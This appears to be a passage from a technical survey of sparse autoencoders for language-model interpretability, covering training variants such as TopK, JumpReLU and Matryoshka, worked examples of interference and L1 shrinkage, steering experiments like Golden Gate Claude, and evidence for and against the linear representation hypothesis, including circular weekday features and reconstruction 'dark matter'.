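Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead latents to point towards activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead initialized each encoder row as a copy of its dictionary direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead even in their largest SAE, compared with up to 90% without such measures.

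### Labelling the latents

Training produces numbered latents with no names. To label one, researchers run the SAE on a large collection of text, find the passages where the latent's value is highest, and look for what those passages have in common. Because there are thousands or millions of latents, they use a language model to do this.

Researchers usually score a latent's label with the method Bills and colleagues used for neurons. A language model predicts the latent's activations from the label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Cunningham and colleagues reported scores for the first five latents of one dictionary. A label about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. Another, about actions that a subject or object performs, scored −0.11, meaning that its predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the real activations.

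The score depends on the passages used to compute it. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if a rater reads only the passages that activate them most, so Bricken and colleagues divided each latent's range into 11 equal bands and drew passages from all of them. Gao and colleagues describe a different problem, using a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" can still score highly because it includes all the places where the unit is active, even though it also includes many where the unit is inactive.

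Labels can also come from people. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". They then looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest.

### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows when the encoder works and when it fails. Suppose that a network stores three features in two dimensions, in directions 120 degrees apart:

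d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, and the three add up to zero. In this example, the SAE has already found the right dictionary, its encoder rows are the same three directions, and b and c are both zero.

| Activation x | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Latent values z | Output x' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2d₁, exact |
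| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | half of x |
| 2d₁ + d₂ | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | (1.5, 0, 0) | 1.5d₁ |
| d₁ + d₂ + d₃ | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

When one feature is active, its interference on the other two latents is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reconstruction is perfect. When two features are active with equal strength, each lowers the other's latent value by 0.5, and the output is half as long as it should be. If one feature is twice as strong as the other, the weaker feature's latent value is zero.

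No choice of encoder weights works for every single feature and every pair. Doubling the weights, for example, gives the right answer for d₁ + d₂ but turns 2d₁ into (4, 0, 0). The first feature's encoder row must have a dot product of 1 with d₁, and its constant must be zero, to read that feature correctly at any strength when it is alone. The row must also have a dot product of 0 with both d₂ and d₃ to read the feature correctly alongside either of the others. These three dot products add up to 1, but they must add up to zero because the three directions do.

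When two features are active, their strengths can still be recovered from the activation. Every point in the plane except the origin can be written in exactly one way as a sum of at most two of these directions with positive strengths, so a slower method that tried the possible pairs would return (1, 1, 0) for d₁ + d₂. Bricken and colleagues considered such methods but preferred the simple encoder, which works much like an MLP layer, partly because a powerful search might recover features that the network itself cannot access. In the last row of the table, the three features cancel completely, so no method could recover them from the activation.

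Real activations have far more dimensions, so the overlaps are much smaller. Two random directions in a space of D dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√D in size. If k other features are active with strength 1 and their directions are random, their contributions partly cancel, and the total interference on one reading is about √(k/D). In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.16 for 100 active features and 0.49 for 1,000. An encoder can easily separate a true reading of 1 from interference of 0.16, but interference of 0.49 would cause many mistakes, especially across thousands of inactive latents. The number of active features must therefore be small compared with the number of dimensions, and smaller still if features that occur together have similar directions.

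### How the L1 penalty shrinks latent values

Even with no interference, the L1 penalty makes the latent values too low. Take an SAE with a single latent, and an activation that extends a units along the latent's direction. With b at zero, the loss for a latent value z is

(a − z)² + λz

The slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when

z = a − λ/2

If a feature's strength a is below λ/2, the best allowed value is zero. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 3 gets the value 2.8, and one of strength 0.5 gets 0.3. For the feature of strength 3, the correct value would give a loss of 1.2, while 2.8 gives 0.04 + 1.12 = 1.16, so training pushes the value below the correct one.

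This effect is partly useful, because many weak readings are interference and the penalty removes every reading below 0.2. But it also subtracts 0.2 from every strong reading, which makes the reconstruction too small. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in trained SAEs. They held each SAE's dictionary and choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, these values were higher on average than those the encoder produced.

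### Variants of the basic design

Most later designs are meant to keep weak latents at zero without lowering the strong ones. In the basic encoder, a single number determines both whether a latent is active and how high its value is. The gated SAE, described in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), uses one set of weights to determine which latents are active and another to set their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the first set's outputs. Because an on/off decision provides no gradient for training, the loss includes a second reconstruction, which a frozen copy of the decoder makes from those same outputs.

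Gao and colleagues use a simpler rule, TopK, which Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. The encoder keeps the k highest readings and sets the others to zero. This fixes the number of active latents in advance, so the L1 penalty is unnecessary and the shrinkage disappears. But every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated it is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably not ideal and that limiting the average number of latents per token would be better.

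BatchTopK, from Bussmann and colleagues, sets such a limit. During training it pools the readings from a whole batch of tokens and keeps the highest ones, k per token on average, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced for SAEs, gives each latent its own threshold, sets any reading below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Its loss penalizes the number of active latents instead of their total value. Both the threshold function and this count change in jumps, so training uses an approximate gradient.

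The following example applies these rules to two tokens and four latents. TopK keeps two latents per token, BatchTopK keeps two on average, and every JumpReLU threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | Token A, readings 3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0.1 | Token B, readings 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 (λ = 0.4) | 2.8, 1.0, 0.8, 0 | 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| TopK | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
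| JumpReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK drops a fairly strong reading on token A and keeps a weak one on token B. The other two rules give matching results here, but JumpReLU can also set a high threshold for a latent with a lot of interference and a low threshold for one with little.

Matryoshka SAEs, also from Bussmann and colleagues, change the dictionary and can be combined with any of these rules. In a large dictionary, the pressure for sparsity can make narrow latents take over cases that belong to a broader one, a problem called absorption. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activation several times, first from a small group of latents, then from a larger group that contains the first, and finally from the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors from these reconstructions. Because the first group has to reconstruct the activation reasonably well by itself, its latents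 tend to stay broad, and the later ones add detail.

Researchers usually compare these designs by how much reconstruction error they leave at a given L0, the average number of active latents. By this measure, Gao and colleagues found TopK better than the basic design and about as good as the gated SAE. They also point out a flaw in the measure. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single latent by having a direction for each possible activation, but it would reveal nothing about the network's features.

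A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses a layer of sparse latents to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Shi and colleagues put transcoders in a separate family because transcoders approximate a step of the network's computation, while an SAE only reconstructs one activation.

### Dictionary learning before language models

The idea of describing data as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary is decades older than its use on language models. Mallat and Zhang used such dictionaries in 1993, and in 1996 Olshausen and Field showed how to learn one from data. Many of the elements they learned from patches of natural photographs were short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

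Another well-known method, k-SVD (2006), alternates between two steps. It holds the dictionary fixed while it searches for the few elements that best reconstruct each data point, then updates the elements one at a time to reduce the remaining error. The search is slow because it starts over for every data point. An SAE replaces it with one matrix multiplication and a nonlinear function, which is less accurate, as the three directions showed, but fast enough for billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods before settling on SAEs.

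Researchers were using sparse autoencoders on images by 2007. In 2017 Subramanian and colleagues applied one to language with a method called SPINE, which converted word embeddings into longer, sparse vectors whose dimensions people could interpret more easily. These embeddings predated transformers and gave each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a transformer's activations. The following year Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to undo superposition, and Bricken and colleagues credit them with focusing on the method early.

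### The first SAEs for language models

Bricken and colleagues studied a network with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on it and examined one with 4,096 most closely. One team member rated the interpretability of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. When the output of the 4,096-latent SAE replaced the real MLP activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With the largest SAE, it kept 94.5%.

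One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which its value is above 5. No single neuron responds to Arabic in this way, and the one whose activations correlate most strongly with the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the latent was fixed at its maximum, the model continued a list of numbers with Arabic script.

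Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of the network with shuffled weights, to see how much of the structure came from the text alone. Many latents in this control responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. This is good evidence that their main results reflect something the network had learned. However, the ratings came from one person, who scored 162 latents and neurons. The researchers also warn that a one-layer network is an unusually favourable case, because its MLP affects the logits almost linearly, which makes the features more likely to be linear too.

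Cunningham and colleagues worked at about the same time on two larger models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream, and their main comparison used dictionaries with twice as many latents as the stream has dimensions. In the early layers, automated labels predicted the activations of latents much better than those of the stream's individual dimensions, random directions, or directions found by two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. They suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that latents there are harder to label from the texts that activate them because they mainly affect the output.

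Cunningham and colleagues also tested which directions matter for a specific task. In sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", the model has to supply the right name. They replaced the values of selected latents with the values from a sentence that called for a different name, and measured how closely the model's predictions matched those for the other sentence. They needed fewer latents than principal components for the same match. An SAE without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the larger dictionary alone does not explain it.

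In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, which left about 12 million in use.

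Many latents stood for fairly abstract things. One was active on several kinds of programming error, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Others responded to the same subject in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. To check whether the latents were just copies of neurons, Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of them with every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

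In a sample of 100 latents and 100 neurons, automated labels also predicted the latents better. This comparison, like those in the two earlier papers, relied mainly on the texts that activate each unit. A neuron like the one Shone and Dunlap found for the name "John" does badly on such a test even though it has a single effect on the output. The ratings therefore show only that latents are easier to label from their inputs than neurons are, though many readers drew a broader conclusion.

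The best-known latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and weaker ones occur on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the latent at ten times its highest observed value and asked the model questions, it described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic later released a public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, in which the model's replies kept returning to the bridge.

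Jørgensen and Hansen describe how to make such a change. Researchers encode the activation, replace one latent value with the number they want, and decode the result. They then add back the original reconstruction error so that the activation changes only as intended. Changing the programming-error latent gave similar results. Setting it to three times its maximum made the model report an error in code that had none. When it was set to a large negative value, the model responded to code with a real error by giving the output that the corrected code would have produced.

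These experiments show that the dictionary directions can change the model's output in the way the labels suggest, even though Templeton and colleagues chose the labels only from the texts that activate the latents. They are weaker evidence of what the latents do in normal use, because a latent never reaches ten times its maximum without intervention, and a latent with a ReLU cannot be negative.

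A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues reported a TopK SAE with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. They judged its quality by substituting its output for the real activations. By the common measure, which compares the resulting damage with that of setting the whole residual stream to zero, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, because setting the stream to zero ruins a model. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated that training a model to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the substitution would take about 10% of the computing power that GPT-4 had needed. They add that a large share of the passages on which their latents were active, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

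Outside researchers could not use the SAEs for Claude directly because Anthropic does not release that model's weights. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. The website Neuronpedia provides automated labels for many of the latents.

### The designs in use in 2026

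Gemma Scope is still a common starting point for research in 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, used its SAEs for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model instead of training their own. Researchers who train SAEs have largely moved away from the basic L1-penalty design, although it remains a standard baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) single out BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the popular choices that also do best on SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. They also include TopK and Matryoshka SAEs in some experiments.

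Their set-up is typical of current academic work. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, using 500 million tokens of web text. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the stream, and between 80 and 320 were active on an average token. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were far larger but had a similar number of latents active at one time.

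## The linearity assumption

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store features as fixed directions that add together, the same form that is built into an SAE's decoder. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, all but five from 2023 or later. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

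As an equation, the hypothesis is

x = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ + r

where x is the activation, b is a constant vector, vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength. The last term, r, is whatever the sum leaves out. Shi and colleagues include a similar term for noise and for structure that the model does not cover. The equation combines four claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

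| Claim | Meaning | Part of the SAE that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | A feature has the same direction in every context | Each latent has one decoder column |
| One dimension | Only a feature's strength can vary | Each latent has one value |
| Addition | Active features add up without changing one another | The decoder takes a plain sum |
| Completeness | Nothing remains except noise | The latents have to reconstruct the whole activation |

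Lewis Smith distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent *some* of their features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent *all* of them that way, which is the completeness claim. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but almost nothing could refute the weak one. Anyone using an SAE needs the features relevant to their question to be linear, which is an assumption between the two.

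### Evidence that features are directions

The oldest evidence comes from word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors of related words differ in consistent ways:

king − queen ≈ man − woman

If this holds generally, one direction separates male from female words whatever else they mean, and moving "king" along it should lead to "queen". How well this works depends on the words. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, gave the right answer to 75% of the questions in one test of such analogies but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

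A linear probe may also fail only because the researcher chose the wrong feature to look for. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. But the model predicts both players' moves. When the researchers instead trained probes for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

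Probes have succeeded on more abstract properties too. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, describes a probe by Marks and Tegmark that could separate true statements from false ones across several topics. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations between things that often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive.

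A probe shows only a correlation, so experiments that change the activation are stronger evidence. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) reports that removing a linear subspace from a model's activations erased most of the information about whether a verb was singular or plural. For at least one concept in two models, editing the subspace also gave precise control over that concept in the next word.

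Two features could each have a fixed direction when alone and still alter each other when together, so the addition claim needs a separate test. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) ran generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together through an image model. The sum of the activations for the two single objects was close to the activation for the combined picture. Over ten such examples, including photographs of a dog and a cat, the match was clearly better than the similarity between the two single pictures would explain. Adding the pixels of the single pictures gave no such match. However, two separate objects in one picture are an easier case than a phrase such as "not good", where one word changes the meaning of the other.

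### Reading a feature and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch defined the hypothesis precisely for concepts with two opposite values, such as male and female. Lee and colleagues break this definition into three parts: the differences between matched pairs of words share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. The probe and the added vector need not point in the same direction.

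Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why the angle between a probe and a steering vector can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and the probe and the steering vector are both (1, 1). If we multiply the layer's first number by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10, the model's outputs stay the same. To have the same effects as before, the steering vector must become (10, 1) and the probe must become (0.1, 1). The angle between them increases from zero to about 79 degrees.

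Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between an SAE's encoder rows and its dictionary directions. This does not by itself indicate that the SAE has failed, because the encoder rows work like probes and the dictionary directions work like steering vectors.

Park and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by defining a different way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, under which the probe and the steering vector agree. They also required a concept's direction to be selective. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as requiring that moving along the direction leave the probabilities of other, separable concepts unchanged. In Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found directions that met their definition for gender, English-to-French translation, and the step from a country to its capital.

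These results have two limits that matter for SAEs. The proofs apply only to the last layer, where the model takes dot products between the activation and a vector for each possible next token, but researchers often train SAEs on middle layers. The definition also needs pairs of opposites, so it doesn't cover concepts without an opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Park and colleagues later extended it to categories such as mammals and animals, but only for the last layer.

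### Days of the week in a circle

The best-known counterexample to the one-dimension claim is how language models represent the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and do the same with the months. A single number could not represent this circle, because Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends of a line.

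Any two one-dimensional features can be plotted together in a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a rule for telling such a pair from a single two-dimensional feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that either vary independently or never occur together. If a place's latitude and longitude are independent in this sense, they are two features. A circle is irreducible, because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, and both coordinates are nonzero at nearly every point. Real activations never fit these conditions exactly, so they measured how close each candidate came.

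Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 about months. They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the part of the activation outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane therefore carried most of the information the model needed about the starting day. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can do this arithmetic.

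The circle is a counterexample to the one-dimension claim but not to linearity in a broader sense, because it lies in a fixed plane and is added to the rest of the activation. Engels and colleagues first titled their paper "Not all language model features are linear" and later changed "linear" to "one-dimensionally linear". Small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, provide a more basic exception. Csordás and colleagues found that these networks stored a token's position in concentric layers that do not fit into any separate linear subspace.

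It is unclear how common irreducible features are in language models. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents. The three groups they had already identified by eye, for days, months and years, ranked in the top 30. They found few other groups they could interpret. They do not know whether other such groups are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.

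### Curves for age, colour and temperature

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for similar structure in properties that vary continuously. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as a person's age, and examined the residual stream at layer 19. Ages and temperatures lay along curves, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl. Such curves and surfaces are manifolds.

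The researchers also moved activations step by step between neighbouring values. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly on tasks that depended on the property, such as describing a temperature in words or naming a colour from its numerical code. The curves therefore affect the model's behaviour and are not just an artefact of plotting.

Bhalla and colleagues describe activations with a more general equation:

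x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Each term is a point on the manifold of one active feature, and mᵢ gives the point's position on that manifold. If the manifold is a ray from the origin, the position is the feature's strength and the term is an ordinary one-dimensional feature. The model still adds the terms together, but it doesn't require features to be one-dimensional.

### Do the points between days mean anything?

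Researchers fit a smooth ring through seven known points, one for each day of the week, so they have to show separately that the points in between mean something. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, which suggested that the ring represents time continuously.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) confirmed the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but interpreted it differently. Naming an hour of the day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it by similar amounts. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by about a minute. A push of the same size outside the weekday plane, along the direction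 that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

They also steered the model around the ring in equal steps. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. A smooth response to steering in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the underlying representation is continuous. Sentences expressing uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved activations inwards along the line from one day to the centre, not around the ring into the gaps between days.

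On this account, weekdays are much closer to seven ordinary features, each with a direction and a strength, than the drawing of a ring suggests. They are still unusual in that all seven share a plane and their order reflects the calendar. Gupta and colleagues also found good evidence for addition. On web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days by roughly the same vector, and subtracting this shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. They tested only one concept, with only seven values, so colours or temperatures may well behave differently.

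A ring can form even when every feature is one-dimensional. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder to compress lists showing which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word was a separate feature, either present or absent. The directions for the 12 months formed a ring in calendar order, because "January" occurs more often with "December" and "February" than with "August". Interference can help when words occur together, since a reading of "December" is also evidence for "Christmas". A linear decoder recovered the months, explaining 98% of their variance.

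Prieto and colleagues contrast this with networks that need the circle for a calculation. They trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, using data in which no pair of numbers occurred together more often than any other. A circle formed anyway, because the network computed with sines and cosines. Accuracy was 94% when they kept only the directions for those values, and 3% when they removed them.

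An SAE is right to use 12 latents if the model stores 12 correlated features, and the circle then describes how those features are arranged. If the model stores one angle, the SAE has split a single feature into 12 pieces. Both explanations may hold for weekdays in a language model, because weekday names occur together in text and the interventions by Engels and colleagues show that some models use the angle.

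### Covering a circle with directions

Suppose that a feature really does take every value around a circle of radius 1. An SAE covers it with n evenly spaced directions, and only the nearest one is active at a time. A point halfway between two neighbours makes an angle of 180°/n with each. The best reconstruction along either has length cos(180°/n), so the unexplained share of the point's squared length is

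largest unexplained share = sin²(180°/n)

With seven directions, this is 19%. With 24, it is 1.7%.

The SAE could avoid the error with only four directions, pointing right, up, left and down. Its ReLU encoder would give each point the correct horizontal and vertical values. But two latents would be active almost everywhere, and their values would add up to more than 1. The table compares these solutions using the L1 loss with λ = 0.1, averaged over the circle. For simplicity, each active latent has the value that gives the best reconstruction.

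| Directions | Active at once | Average unexplained share | Average sum of latent values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.27 | 0.127 |
| 7 | 1 | 6.4% | 0.97 | 0.161 |
| 12 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.99 | 0.121 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.6% | 1.00 | 0.105 |

With 12 or more directions, the loss is lower when latents cover the circle piece by piece than it is for the exact solution. Each latent then responds to a short arc and gets a narrow label. Adding latents makes the labels narrower, and none of them describes the circle.

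A trained encoder cannot switch between latents as sharply as this calculation assumes, but it behaves similarly. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ordinary ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. As they added latents, each covered a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly. The circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling.

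### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In subspace capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold, and the group has no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions. The four-direction solution is close to this, but it needs extra latents because their values cannot be negative. In tiling, different latents specialise in different regions. Tiling includes shattering, where the regions barely overlap, as with the seven directions above, and dilution, where many overlapping latents are active together and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

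Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder will capture a manifold in k dimensions if the reconstruction is accurate and the dictionary meets two conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span the manifold's subspace, and the dot product of any two dictionary directions must be less than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a circle, which needs two dimensions, the limit is 1/3. Seven evenly spaced directions exceed this limit, because the dot product between neighbours is 0.62.

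The number of active latents also matters. In tests on artificial data made from circles, spheres, helices and other known shapes, TopK SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes with about four active latents. They shattered the shapes with fewer and diluted them with many more.

The researchers then trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. On average, reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which they classify as dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had latents for the final digit, which activated once every ten years, and other latents that carried information about the decade. Someone reading the latents' labels could reasonably conclude that the model stores digits and decades separately, and would miss the curve the years lie on.

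### Curved features and dictionary size

Tiling may also keep an SAE from finding other features. In the model that Michaud and colleagues use, training puts each latent where it reduces the average loss most, so many latents can go to a common feature before any go to a rare one.

Suppose the circle in the table is present in 1% of activations, and five one-dimensional features are each present in one activation in a million. Five extra latents could increase the number of directions representing the circle from 7 to 12. This would lower the loss by 0.04 whenever the circle is present, or by 0.0004 on average. If the latents represented the five rare features instead, they would lower the loss by 0.9 whenever one of those features is present, but by only 0.0000045 on average. Adding directions to the circle therefore reduces the average loss almost 90 times as much, although only the latents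 for the rare features would reveal anything new about the network.

To see what happens in larger dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a curved feature with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. A small β means that each extra latent keeps reducing the loss a little. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller,

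features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Nobody knows whether this happens in real models, because α and β are both unknown. Michaud and colleagues give one reason to think it may not. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss soon levelled off. The weekday activations that Gupta and colleagues studied vary in this way, since they move closer to the centre as the day becomes less clear from the sentence.

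### Recovering the curve from the latents

An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry in its output, even when its latents tile a curve and no single latent describes it. Researchers can therefore try to regroup the latents afterwards.

Engels and colleagues found the circles for days and months by grouping latents whose dictionary directions had high cosine similarity, then reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Intervening on the plane they recovered from the Mistral SAE also changed the model's answers, though at layer 8 the effect was somewhat smaller than with a plane they had fitted directly to the weekday prompts. When they used both planes unchanged at layer 6, the SAE plane still changed the answers, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

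However, latents that belong to the same group don't always have similar directions. If an SAE captures a plane with directions at right angles, their cosine similarity is zero. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which latents are active together, using the Ising model from physics. For each pair, the model estimates how strongly one latent's activity goes with the other's, after accounting for all the other latents and how often each is active. A group can show up as positive links, when its latents jointly capture a manifold, or as negative links, when they tile separate regions of it and so are rarely active together.

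In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, these links separated the three groups clearly, but cosine similarity did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method found the colour and temperature groups without labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping a workaround, because latents that take part in several manifolds blur the groups. They would prefer a tool designed to look for curved features from the start.

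### What the sum leaves out

Even a dictionary that handled curves would be incomplete if the network computes anything it doesn't represent as a feature. Smith considers the weak version of the hypothesis well supported but doubts the strong one, because finding many linear features reveals little about what else a network contains. He argues that a system can act on knowledge without representing it anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because it searched 200 moves ahead, and no single internal value holds that reason. A network might likewise follow a rule through a collection of habits, with no direction that represents the rule. If so, a plan to make models safe by listing and checking all their features would miss part of what they do.

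The reconstruction error, which researchers call dark matter, gives a rough idea of how much current SAEs leave out. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of this error is a linear function of the activation. They used existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a matrix to predict each activation's error from the activation. The matrix explained about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs.

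The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, as expected if it contains features that smaller SAEs have not yet learned. At a fixed L0, the unpredictable part remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, though it fell slightly in some other layers. The unpredictable part also seems harder to break into features. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to label.

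An SAE can produce nonlinear errors even when the network's features are all linear, so this does not prove that the network has nonlinear features. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the SAE reconstructed 2d₁ and 2d₂ exactly but returned only half of d₁ + d₂. A linear map that predicts no error for 2d₁ and 2d₂ must also predict none for d₁ + d₂, so it cannot predict this error. Engels and colleagues tested whether weak encoders caused the unpredictable error by replacing them with a slower search that used the same dictionaries. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the unpredictable part hardly changed. Because the dictionaries stayed the same, a poor dictionary could still be the cause.

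Curved features would also leave this kind of error. For the circle covered by seven directions, the best linear map predicts only about 6% of the error. A larger dictionary could reduce that error by covering the circle more finely, but the unpredictable error in the middle layers did not fall with larger dictionaries. Tiling of common features is therefore unlikely to explain all of it.

Another test by Engels and colleagues supports the hypothesis for most of the activation. If an activation is a sum of nearly orthogonal directions, its squared length is approximately

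|x|² ≈ a₁² + a₂² + … + aₘ²

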